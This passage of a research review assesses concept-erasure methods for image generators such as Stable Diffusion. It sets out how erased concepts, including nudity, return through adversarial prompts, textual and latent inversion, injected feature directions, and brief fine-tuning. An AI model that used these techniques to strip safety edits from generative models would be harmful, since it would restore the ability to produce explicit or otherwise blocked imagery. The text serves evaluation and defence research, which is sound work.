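The CLIP score for the filled-in area alone is more useful, with lower scores being better. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector method, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector model resisted learned vectors well but still restored recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. ESD-u did better than gradient ascent, which would not be expected from the division into avoidance and destruction.

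The conference version of the paper adds *classifier guidance*. The team trained a small classifier to recognize the concept in partly denoised latents, then used it to steer each denoising step towards the concept. According to Lu and colleagues, this revealed traces of concepts even in models where other probes had found none.

Their remaining test, *concept tracing*, tracks what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger. Under gradient ascent and the task vector method, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept and often settled on one substitute. Under ESD, the pictures became varied, and stronger edits then changed them little. This fits the two mechanisms, but Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. Concept ablation, for instance, trains a model to draw an ordinary cat for "Grumpy Cat", so getting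 the same ordinary cat every time would not show that the model has lost the concept of Grumpy Cat.

A model can also resist the probes because its general ability to generate images has been damaged. The classifier recognized unrelated concepts in 52% to 53% of pictures from the gradient ascent and STEREO models, compared with 70% to 75% for ESD, UCE and RECE. A model that is worse at drawing everything will be worse at drawing churches, whether or not the concept has been removed.

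Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. That seems right for the simpler methods and the subjects they tested, though they did not test nudity or violence.

### Learned words and inverted pictures

Besides writing prompts, ordinary users of image generators teach a model a new "word" for their own dog, or load a photograph to edit it. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested in *M-ErasureBench* whether erased concepts come back through these routes. They used ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes adversarial training, to erase ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and frogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used an object detector to check for the erased object.

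With ordinary prompts, the object appeared in 96.1% of the original model's pictures, 26.5% of ESD's, 18.5% of UCE's and 15.0% of Receler's. With black-box adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the rate rose to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE but was almost unchanged for Receler, at 14.8%. Receler therefore looks safe if attackers can control only the text prompt.

The team found the learned "words" with textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and searches for a vector that makes it reproduce a reference picture. They used latent inversion for image editing, running the denoising process backwards from a finished picture to find starting noise that would lead to it. An attacker with white-box access can use either method on the erased model, while one with black-box access has to use another model of the same design and hope the result transfers.

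For methods without adversarial training, white-box attacks with a blank prompt brought back the erased object more than 90% of the time. Black-box attacks were less reliable. According to the supplement to the published version of *M-ErasureBench* (2026), learned vectors from another model succeeded less than half the time for most categories. With slightly altered reference pictures, the rate passed 50% for ESD and UCE on birds, cats, deer and trucks. Inverted pictures transferred better, succeeding more than half the time for most categories when the prompt was blank.

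One result from the white-box test with inverted pictures supports the avoidance account. When the prompt was blank or just said "image", nearly every category came back more than half the time. The rate fell below 50% only when the prompt named the erased object, and then only for a few categories, such as deer and horses. Naming the object made the erased model less likely to draw it, which we would expect if the edit responds mainly to the word.

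The 90% figure is weaker evidence about whether the model retains the concept. Latent inversion is designed to reproduce a particular picture, and people use it to edit photographs that the model never saw in training. The starting noise it finds already contains much of the picture's content, so a high rate may partly measure how well noise can store a picture.

One objection to this kind of test is that the recovered noise might be so unusual that no one would ever meet it by chance. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found starting latents, across nine erasure methods and six concepts, that produced good pictures of the erased concept and were about as likely as those for ordinary pictures. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show how much of the picture comes from the noise and how much from the model.

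### IRECE

Weng and colleagues also propose a repair called IRECE, which works during image generation and needs no further training. Partway through a picture, the original model's cross-attention shows which regions respond to the erased concept's name. The program marks every region above a threshold and replaces it with fresh noise:

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ ξ

Here x is the unfinished latent, ξ is new random noise, M is a map with a 1 in the marked regions and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means point-by-point multiplication. If four neighbouring patches have attention scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the program keeps the first two patches and wipes the other two. The erased model then fills the wiped patches with something else.

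IRECE reduced the return of erased objects by up to 40% in the hardest test, white-box latent inversion. This is useful for a company that lets customers upload pictures for editing, but like other safeguards that run during generation, IRECE does little for open models. It also needs a copy of the original model to locate the concept, and a developer who has erased a concept is unlikely to want to release the unerased model too.

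### A direction from the original model

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether restoring a few of a model's internal features brings back an erased concept. Its method, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder for this test, whereas OrthoEraser uses one for a different purpose.

SAE-Audit compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same street. Suppose a feature in the original model averages 0.9 for the cat prompts and 0.1 for the dog prompts, a difference of 0.8. If the difference is only 0.2 in the erased model, the feature has lost three-quarters of its response to cats. SAE-Audit selects 30 features that responded strongly to the concept before erasure and weakly afterwards. The original model's average differences on those features form a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activity that the program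 adds to the erased model during image generation without changing the weights or the prompt.

As a control, the team gave the same values to randomly chosen features. If any such disturbance could break the erasure, the random pattern should break it too. They tested both patterns on scenes they had not used to choose the features, after checking that the erased model did not draw the concept on its own.

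The study covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the methods, *SDErasure*, finds the denoising steps at which a concept forms and concentrates the training there. The table gives selected results, with the random control for nudity in the third column.

| Method | Nudity | Nudity, random control | Cat | Van Gogh | Spider-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 71% | 6% | 74% | 12% | 24% |
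| ESD-u | 48% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| UCE | 59% | 5% | 76% | 15% | 55% |
| SPEED | 74% | 0% | 72% | not tested | not tested |
| MACE | 77% | 0% | 62% | not tested | 3% |
| SDErasure | not tested | not tested | 81% | not tested | 33% |

Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of SAE-Audit's tests, depending on the erasure method. The rate was highest for MACE, which was among the methods most resistant to adversarial prompts for nudity. But SAE-Audit requires the weights of both the erased model and the original, and anyone who has the original could use that instead. Its results are therefore more useful for diagnosing whether the concept remains than as evidence of a threat, unless someone with both models shares a direction they have found with people who have only the erased one.

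The team counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. By that standard, the concept was recovered in 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept for objects and nudity, compared with 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted subjects. Monet's style was never recovered, while Seurat's was recovered under all five methods tested. In two of the Seurat cases, however, a further check suggested that the detector might be responding to dotted painting in general.

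These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran every test twice, with different rules for where in the network to add the direction, and the table shows the stronger result. With one rule throughout, 22 or 37 of the 67 combinations recovered, depending on the rule, instead of 40. They also made some design choices after looking at the test results, and they call the whole set exploratory.

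They then fixed the method in advance and tested it on new scenes for one combination, cats erased with UCE. Cats appeared in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the table. The random control produced no cats. Nobody has repeated the nudity tests this way, so the gap between nudity and its controls is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

Detectors can also mistake part of an object for the whole. Some pictures that counted as cats had cat fur but no cat, and some bicycle pictures were filled with repeated frames that crowded out the person in the prompt. Three people judged a sample of the cat pictures and found a recognizable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

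There is little evidence from newer models. After a method called Double Projections erased a spaniel from FLUX.1-schnell, the spaniel returned in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 for the random control. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

### Recovery or reconstruction?

SAE-Audit's direction comes from a model that can still draw the concept. Shi and colleagues found that the direction carries enough information to produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The erased model might therefore be building the concept from what the direction supplies, or it might be using knowledge that tuning left behind. Shi and colleagues leave both explanations open.

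The random control doesn't settle whether the concept was removed or only suppressed. It shows that only the right features work, but those features also carry the information. Testing a direction for the wrong concept has the same limitation. That direction succeeded 4% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the right one, but one would expect this difference under either explanation.

The same problem affects several of the other probes. A picture partly generated by the original model may already contain the outline of a church, and a classifier that steers towards churches has learned what churches look like. Textual inversion was designed to describe objects that a model had never seen, so the 71% rate for UCE could include some pictures that the search built from other things the model had learned.

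A fairer test would run the same probe on a model that never learned the concept. Rajan and colleagues' ImageNet study provides suitable models: one trained only on dogs and their relatives, and others trained on everything, from which the team then erased all but that group. If a learned vector made an erased model draw trucks far more often than the dogs-only model, that would be good evidence that some knowledge of trucks had survived the erasure. Recovered trucks would not show this if both models drew them equally often.

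This control is harder to run for SAE-Audit because separately trained models organize their internal activity differently, so a direction from one may not represent anything in the other. A researcher could get around this by using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character absent from Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. They could fine-tune a copy of the model until it drew the character, then take a direction from the copy and add it to the original. If Sprigatito appeared, a direction would be enough to produce a concept the model had never learned, and the nudity results would be much weaker evidence about what erasure leaves behind.

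If a probe supplies no information about the concept, any picture of the concept must come from what the model retained. Shi and colleagues also tested erased models this way by adding noise, generating one picture per test instead of taking the best of several. The concept returned in 4% of tests overall and 9% of those for nudity. These rates are low, but they show that at least some of the erased models had only suppressed nudity.

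A failed probe is even harder to interpret than a successful one, because a concept that seems to have been removed may still come back under a different probe. SAE-Audit recovered almost nothing for Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner when it used sparse directions built from selected features, but it recovered the brushwork of all three when it used the average difference across all the activity. Similarly, ESD-u passed every test under one rule for where to add the direction, but nudity came back under the other.

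If anyone can recover the concept from the erased model even once without using outside information, the concept was not removed. Repeated failures to recover it don't prove removal, so a developer can at most show that the erased model does no better than a model that never learned the concept, across many different probes. This comparison should include how quickly each model learns the concept when fine-tuned.

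### Erasing the picture instead of the word

If the problem is that tuning cuts the link between a word and a picture, a natural solution is to train on the pictures. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of images. The source image shows the concept, and an editing program makes a second version that removes the concept but changes as little else as possible. For nudity, the program adds clothes and leaves the person and the room unchanged.

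Training adds noise to the source image and asks the model to denoise it into the counterpart. For a noisy latent

z_t = α z_source + σ ε

the model's prediction should move towards

target = (z_t − α z_counterpart) / σ

where α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise, and ε is the noise that the program added. Take one number in the latent, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. If the source value is 1.0 and the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The ordinary correct answer is 0.5, which leads back to the source. If the counterpart's value is 0.4, the new target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. The model now treats part of the unwanted picture as noise, and subtracting that noise leaves 0.4.

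VisualErase trains the model towards this target with both the source image's caption and a blank prompt. The blank prompt is the important addition because it covers what the model does with a partly formed picture of the concept without text, which ESD's target does not. A retention term keeps the model's predictions for the counterparts close to the original model's.

The team compared it with eight other methods for erasing Van Gogh's style, using seven attacks. Six attacks search for prompts or learned vectors, and the seventh, TINA+, uses inversion without any text. For some of the methods, the table shows the share of pictures that a classifier recognized as Van Gogh's style.

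| Method | Ordinary prompts | White-box prompt search | Learned vector | TINA+ (no text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn blocked nearly every written prompt for Van Gogh's style, but TINA+ still recovered the style almost as often as it did from the original model. VisualErase blocked both the written prompts and TINA+. The most successful of the seven attacks against VisualErase worked 8% of the time for a celebrity's face and 0.1% of the time for nudity. Image quality changed little in the Van Gogh test, with FID rising from 14.0 to 14.7.

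These are the best results so far for a method that tries to erase the visual concept as well as its link to the word, and they show that a model can resist text-free attacks without being ruined. They are less conclusive than the row of zeros makes them look, however. Most of the rates in the Van Gogh test are multiples of 2%, so each probably comes from about 50 pictures, and an attack that fails on all 50 could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%. The tests cover only one style, one celebrity and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang and colleagues also developed TINA+ themselves, and training with a blank prompt prepares the model for much the same situation that TINA+ creates.

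For nudity, the team replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. That is reasonable, but the 0.1% is therefore not comparable with nudity rates from studies that used NudeNet. VisualErase also needs source images that show the concept, so it cannot be used directly on CSAM.

Another reason to doubt that VisualErase removes a concept completely is that the network must still tell half-formed nudes from other half-formed pictures to turn only the nudes into clothed figures. Some knowledge of nudity may therefore survive in the weights. None of the seven attacks adds a direction to the network's internal activity, so SAE-Audit would be a good next test, provided it includes a model that never learned the concept.

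## Does erasure survive further training?

The tests so far did not change the erased model's weights, but many people who download an open model fine-tune it, usually to teach it a style or a character.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless pictures can bring back a concept that was erased from it, which researchers call concept resurgence. People can also restore the concept deliberately, usually by training the model on pictures of it. Resurgence is a danger to people who want a safe model, and deliberate restoration shows how well erasure withstands attempts to undo it.

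*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that resurgence can also happen when customers fine-tune a closed model through a company's paid service.

### Concept resurgence

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then fine-tuned each model on pictures that did not show the erased concepts. The four tasks were erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). The table gives the share of pictures in which an automated judge recognized the erased concept, before and after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

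| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | no usable model |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
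| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The celebrities that ESD had erased came back almost completely after fine-tuning on only 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. UCE's erasure lasted best, but its result on unsafe content is weak evidence about resurgence because UCE had barely erased that content. The same is true of SalUn's results on objects and unsafe content. The Iron Man figures come from only five prompts, so small differences there mean little.

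The team also tested ESD, SDD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.1. With ESD, the rate for celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, and the rate for unsafe content rose from 15.5% to 78.0%. With UCE, the rate for celebrities stayed below 1%.

The fine-tuning images always came from the same broad area as the erased concept: other celebrities, other characters, other objects, or harmless images from I2P prompts. An "unrelated" image could therefore be one of a different actor, and the study does not show what happens after fine-tuning on more distant subjects, such as landscapes.

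Erasing more concepts at once made the resurgence of erased concepts much worse for ESD but not for the other six methods. ESD's erasure lasted longer when it tuned the cross-attention layers, and only slightly longer still when it tuned all the other layers too. Shortening the later fine-tuning did not prevent resurgence, since celebrities erased with MACE began to return after just 20 steps.

With ESD, SDD, UCE and MACE, an erased object sometimes appeared in response to a prompt for something else, such as a car when the prompt was for an airplane. This happened for fewer than 1% of prompts.

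In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found a similar difference between layers. After erasing a concept, they fine-tuned the model on up to 500 pictures, starting with subjects close to that concept and moving to more distant ones. Van Gogh's style returned under ESD-u but not under ESD-x, which tunes only cross-attention. Golf balls returned under both, after only 50 pictures with ESD-u. Neither concept returned under Receler. The ESD-u results are a problem for developers because ESD-u is the version suited to erasing nudity.

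### Why a small change can undo an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified diffusion model that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix. Erasure removes the matrix's effect along certain directions. Later training can push the weights back along those directions if its updates overlap with them. For example, erasing one actor and later training the model to draw another better both affect how it draws faces in general.

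Even a slight overlap can matter if nothing resists the push. The resistance comes from curvature, which measures how steeply the training error rises as the weights move. Where the error is nearly flat, a weak push moves the weights a long way. In the simplified model, the smallest possible movement along the erased directions is proportional to

√((1 − α)γ) / (αλ + 1 − α)

Here γ is the overlap, α is the proportion of picture to noise at a given noise level, and λ is how much the fine-tuning pictures vary along the erased directions. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.04, the expression is about 0.06 when λ is 1 and 0.58 when λ is 0.01, so the same overlap moves the weights about nine times as far when the fine-tuning pictures hardly vary in those directions.

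The team's conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable is stronger than the formula supports. In the formula, γ is the smallest overlap between the concept and any fine-tuning direction, so the guaranteed movement is zero if even one direction has no overlap. The formula also describes movement in the weights, not changes in the pictures, and real image generators are not linear.

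The effect of further training depends both on how far the weights move and on how much harm a given movement does. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, relate the second factor to the curvature of a measure of harmfulness. Near a point where harmfulness is at its lowest, moving one weight by ξ raises harmfulness by about ½hξ², where h is the curvature. If ξ is 0.1, the rise is 0.01 when h is 2 and 1 when h is 200. An erased model can therefore look safe but have such high curvature that ordinary fine-tuning easily makes it more harmful.

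### Restoring a concept on purpose

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore them. They had access to the weights and used two kinds of short fine-tuning. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the object in the model's images.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | Restored, first kind | Restored, second kind |
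|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Each run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Some odd cases did not fit the averages. UCE had failed to erase golf balls, which the classifier still recognized 68.5% of the time, and one kind of fine-tuning lowered that figure to 15%. Fine-tuning also restored five artists' styles, but some similarity scores rose to more than four times the original model's. That suggests the fine-tuned models were imitating the pictures used for fine-tuning rather than recovering the original model's abilities.

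*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a similar test on Van Gogh's style, again with access to the weights. The test involved training six erased models further on pictures in that style and tracking the erasure rate, which falls as the style returns. After 100 steps, the rate was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. The rate for CeFlune, the paper's own method, fell from 99% to 0%.

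AdvUnlearn kept a rate of 72.5%, but the test trained only additions to the U-Net, which favoured AdvUnlearn because its protection is in the text encoder.

### The cost of relearning

Restoring a concept does not prove that the model still knew it, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 also learned Sprigatito through fine-tuning. A simple ratio compares the erased model with one that never learned the concept:

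relearning ratio = training needed to restore the concept / training needed to teach it from nothing

The erased model and the comparison model should train on the same pictures until they reach the same success rate. If the erased model needs 100 steps and the comparison model needs 1,000, the ratio is 0.1, and the erased model has kept most of what it needed to produce the concept. A ratio near 1 would be good evidence of removal. The concept could still be easy to restore if both models learned it in minutes, so a developer also needs to know the absolute amount of training required.

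None of these studies measured the ratio, but the resurgence results come close. A model that had never seen a particular actor could not learn his face from pictures of ten other people. ESD's rate for the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95% after training on such pictures, so knowledge of their faces must still have been in the weights. MACE's smaller rise, to 39%, shows the same thing.

UCE's 0.4% is harder to interpret because the face may still be stored in the model. UCE changes how the model responds to a name, and further training on pictures of other people probably does little to reconnect that name with the face.

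The deliberate restorations are weaker evidence about what the models retained, because the further training may have taught the capability again. They are still strong evidence about safety, because restoring a capability can take only seven minutes on one graphics card, whether it was retained or relearned.

### ResAlign

Developers can try to prepare a model for later fine-tuning while they erase the concept. An early attempt, *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, trained the model to keep its internal representations of clean and harmful pictures far apart. Li and colleagues instead simulate the fine-tuning. Their method, ResAlign, looks for weights θ that minimize

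H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

H measures harmfulness and R measures damage to ordinary pictures. θ′ is the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, so the bracketed term measures how much harmfulness fine-tuning brings back.

Suppose one candidate model has a harmfulness of −0.40 that rises to −0.10 after fine-tuning, and another starts at −0.35 and rises only to −0.33. Ordinary erasure would select the first because it starts lower. With β = 0.7, and ignoring R, the first scores −0.40 + 0.7 × 0.30 = −0.19 and the second scores −0.35 + 0.7 × 0.02 = −0.336. ResAlign therefore selects the second.

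The difficult part is working out how to change θ so that θ′ becomes safer. Tracing the effect back through every fine-tuning step takes far too much memory. ResAlign assumes instead that fine-tuning ends at a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to the starting weights:

θ′ minimizes F(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

F is the ordinary training error on the new pictures, and this γ controls how far the weights may move. The compromise lets the program estimate the necessary change from the final weights alone. For a single weight, this estimate is the slope of H at θ′ divided by 1 + γk, where k is the curvature of F. If γ and k are both 1, changing the starting weight has half as much effect on harmfulness as changing the final weight.

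The simulated fine-tuning rounds last 5 to 30 steps and vary in their pictures and training method. This variety mattered most. After real fine-tuning, a version with no simulation produced nudity in 22.7% of pictures, and one with a fixed simulation did so in 18.3%. Varying the simulated pictures cut the figure to 3.2%, and also varying the training method cut it to 1.9%.

The main test used 931 sexual prompts from I2P and 200 steps of harmless fine-tuning. One fine-tuning set contained people and art styles, and the other contained pictures users made with Stable Diffusion. The original model produced nudity 36.0% of the time.

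| Method | Before fine-tuning | After people and art styles | After users' pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| RACE | 3.1% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn's result shows that resistance to adversarial prompts doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. All the methods did worse on the users' pictures, possibly because Stable Diffusion had made those pictures and training on its output pulls a model back towards the original. Some of ResAlign's simulated rounds used pictures for prompts from the same collection, which may have helped it even though the two sets of prompts did not overlap.

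ResAlign still did much better than the other methods when fine-tuning was extended to 500 steps. It also worked on SDXL, where the nudity rate rose from 3.3% to 4.4% on the first set and 5.9% on the second. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate was at most 0.5% after four kinds of personalization on harmless pictures.

Part of this success comes from ResAlign's measure of harmfulness, which rewards the model for denoising explicit pictures badly. As a result, sexual prompts often produce distorted or mosaic-like images. A version that used ESD's target instead gave more natural results, but it started at 6.1% and rose to 8.2% and 11.8%.

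ResAlign protects much less well against deliberate attempts to restore the erased ability. In a test designed to bypass it, after 200 steps of training on explicit pictures, 24% of the model's output contained nudity, two-thirds of the original rate. Li and colleagues accept that perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the model the lost ability as if it were a new skill.

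Measuring how much of that 24% was relearned would require running the same 200 fine-tuning steps on a model that never learned nudity. But a white-box search for adversarial prompts succeeded against ResAlign 33.9% of the time without any fine-tuning, so the model could evidently still draw nudity. ResAlign makes suppression much more durable against accidents, which is valuable, but it does not meet the relearning standard.

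### Hardening a model after erasure

Aladawi and colleagues offer a cheaper defence that takes about six minutes and works on a model that another method has already erased. The developer picks things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball. The program finds the main directions of the network's activity for those things and removes them from each further training update:

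g′ = g − gP

where g is the update and P picks out the part that lies along those directions. If the update is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), only (0, 4) remains.

After hardening, recognition of Van Gogh's style under ESD-u peaked at 28.6%, down from 71.4% and just below the team's 30% threshold for counting a concept as returned. Golf balls still returned, but later than before, and their recognition peaked at 40% instead of 75%. Under ESD-x, hardening did not delay their return.

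The restriction applies only to the developer's own updates, not to training by later users. It therefore does not support the paper's claim of a guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure.

### "Irreversible" unlearning

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, attribute the return of erased concepts to unfinished training. Many erasure methods push a model away from the concept while a retention term keeps it close to the original. This training does not converge, so the model ends up partway between the two goals. Further training on harmless pictures removes the push, and the weights move back toward the original.

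Their alternative, DiMUM, doesn't simulate fine-tuning. It pairs captions that name the erased concept with pictures of something else and trains in the ordinary way:

L = β · (error on the new pairs) + (error on ordinary pairs)

To erase Van Gogh, the team paired his name with abstract paintings. Both terms in the training loss are ordinary denoising errors, so the model can settle at a new solution, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to move it from there. The approach resembles the simpler variant of concept ablation that Kumari and colleagues tried and rejected.

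The team tested it against someone who has the weights, doesn't know what the developer erased, and fine-tunes only on other material. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 50 art styles for 20,000 steps. Before the reversal, every method had cut Van Gogh's style to 2% or less. The next table shows the style's highest rate during 10,000 steps of reversal, for three lengths of erasure training.

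| Method | 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 erasure steps | 5,000 erasure steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| SHS | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% |

A picture counted if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions, so the high rates are somewhat inflated. Longer erasure training helped SalUn and SHS almost as much as switching to DiMUM did, so some of the fragility in other studies may come from stopping erasure too early.

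About 400 steps of further training were enough to reverse concept ablation, ESD and EraseDiff. Teaching the model 50 styles took 20,000 steps, an average of 400 per style, so the step count alone doesn't show that relearning a style takes less training than learning it the first time. The reversal used no pictures labelled as Van Gogh's, which is stronger evidence that relearning was easy. But the pictures it used came from the original model, so they may have helped move the weights back towards their original values.

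The team also trained a small model for a million steps on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They erased one class at a time, then tried to reverse each erasure by training the model on the other nine classes for 60,000 steps. When the erasure had run for 20,000 steps, this further training brought the erased class back in 19% to 81% of pictures under SalUn and 3% to 25% under DiMUM. When DiMUM ran for 40,000 steps, the three classes that were hardest to keep erased stayed below 6%.

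These are good results against harmless fine-tuning, but "irreversible" is too strong. The team never tried to restore a concept by training on pictures of it, and DiMUM changes what the model draws for a name without directly training it to forget the picture. The relearning ratio could be measured on CIFAR-10 with little compute by training a second model on nine classes, then teaching the tenth to both models with the same pictures and counting the steps each one needs.

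## What erasure costs in ordinary use

A model that answered every prompt with a black image would get a perfect erasure score but be useless, as Koma, Kasaei and colleagues point out in *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026). Most people who use a safeguarded model never ask for the erased concept, so they care about how well the model still draws everything else.

### Why erasing one concept affects others

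A diffusion model has no separate compartment for each concept. The cross-attention matrix that processes the word "nudity" also processes "banana". Suppose a developer changes that matrix just enough to give an erased word c a new output. The output for any other word u then changes too:

change for u = (u · c / c · c) × change for c

If another word's vector has the same length as the erased word's and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, the other word's output moves 60% as far as the erased word's. A developer can protect some words, as UCE does, but can't list every word the edit might affect.

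Concepts also overlap in pictures. In *EraseBench*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) mapped which parts of a picture Stable Diffusion linked to each word. The maps for "cat" and "elephant" each covered the matching animal, but the maps for "snake" and "turtle" each covered both animals, so an edit aimed at one could easily damage the other.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, erased the yellow cartoon character Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then asked for ten pictures of a banana. The original model drew a recognizable banana eight times. After erasure with UCE it did so six times, with MACE four times, with ESD twice and with Receler once. MACE also got the colour wrong, which suggests that erasing Pikachu removed some of the model's knowledge of yellow. Ten pictures is a small sample, and the team chose "banana" from words that CLIP places close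 to "Pikachu", so the overlap between the words may partly explain the failures.

### Similar animals and similar artists

Amara and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time, then prompted each model for related things, including objects that look alike (cats and tigers), artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and koi) and things people often mention together (the sun and the moon). The table shows how often CLIP recognized what the prompt asked for. Lower is better in the first column, which covers the erased objects.

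| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Common pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 36.7% | 57.5% |

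UCE did the least damage to ordinary use but also erased the least, and prompts that used a synonym for the erased object still produced it 68% of the time. Receler erased the most and did the most damage in three of the four groups.

Erasure can lower the quality of a picture even when it still shows the right subject. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that erasure should have left intact, with one picture in each pair from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE. Participants preferred the original's quality 74% of the time. For the match to the prompt, they preferred the original 56% of the time and mostly had no preference otherwise. The participants all came from the researchers' own institution, but the difference in quality is large, and UCE had the best scores for related concepts.

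UCE can do more damage to related concepts than this. *UnHype* (2026), which introduces another erasure method, reports a test of UCE on five groups of similar-looking classes, such as breeds of dog. Each group had two classes to erase and three to keep. UCE cut recognition of the erased classes to 2.9%, but recognition of the classes it should have kept was only 5.6%. In the earlier object test, UCE spared related concepts but did not erase its targets thoroughly.

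### Red cars and wooden birds

People rarely prompt a model with a single noun. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, built from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names an object and can specify one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Each attribute can also be left out, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in all. After a developer erases "car", the model should no longer draw "a small red wooden car" but should still draw a bus.

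The team tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before erasure, CLIP recognized the target concept, including its variants, in 93% of pictures. Afterward, it did so in 23% (RECE) to 34% (SPM). For concepts that should have survived, the recognition rate fell from 92% to between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE). The damage was worst for the concepts closest to the erased one. After the team erased "blue couch", for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

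Erasing a broad category had little effect on its members. When the team erased "vehicle" and then asked for cars, buses and their variants, CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. This could be a serious problem for "violence", another broad category, which the benchmark doesn't test. Erasing an object's 63 variants one after another worked better than erasing them all together, but it requires running the method 63 times.

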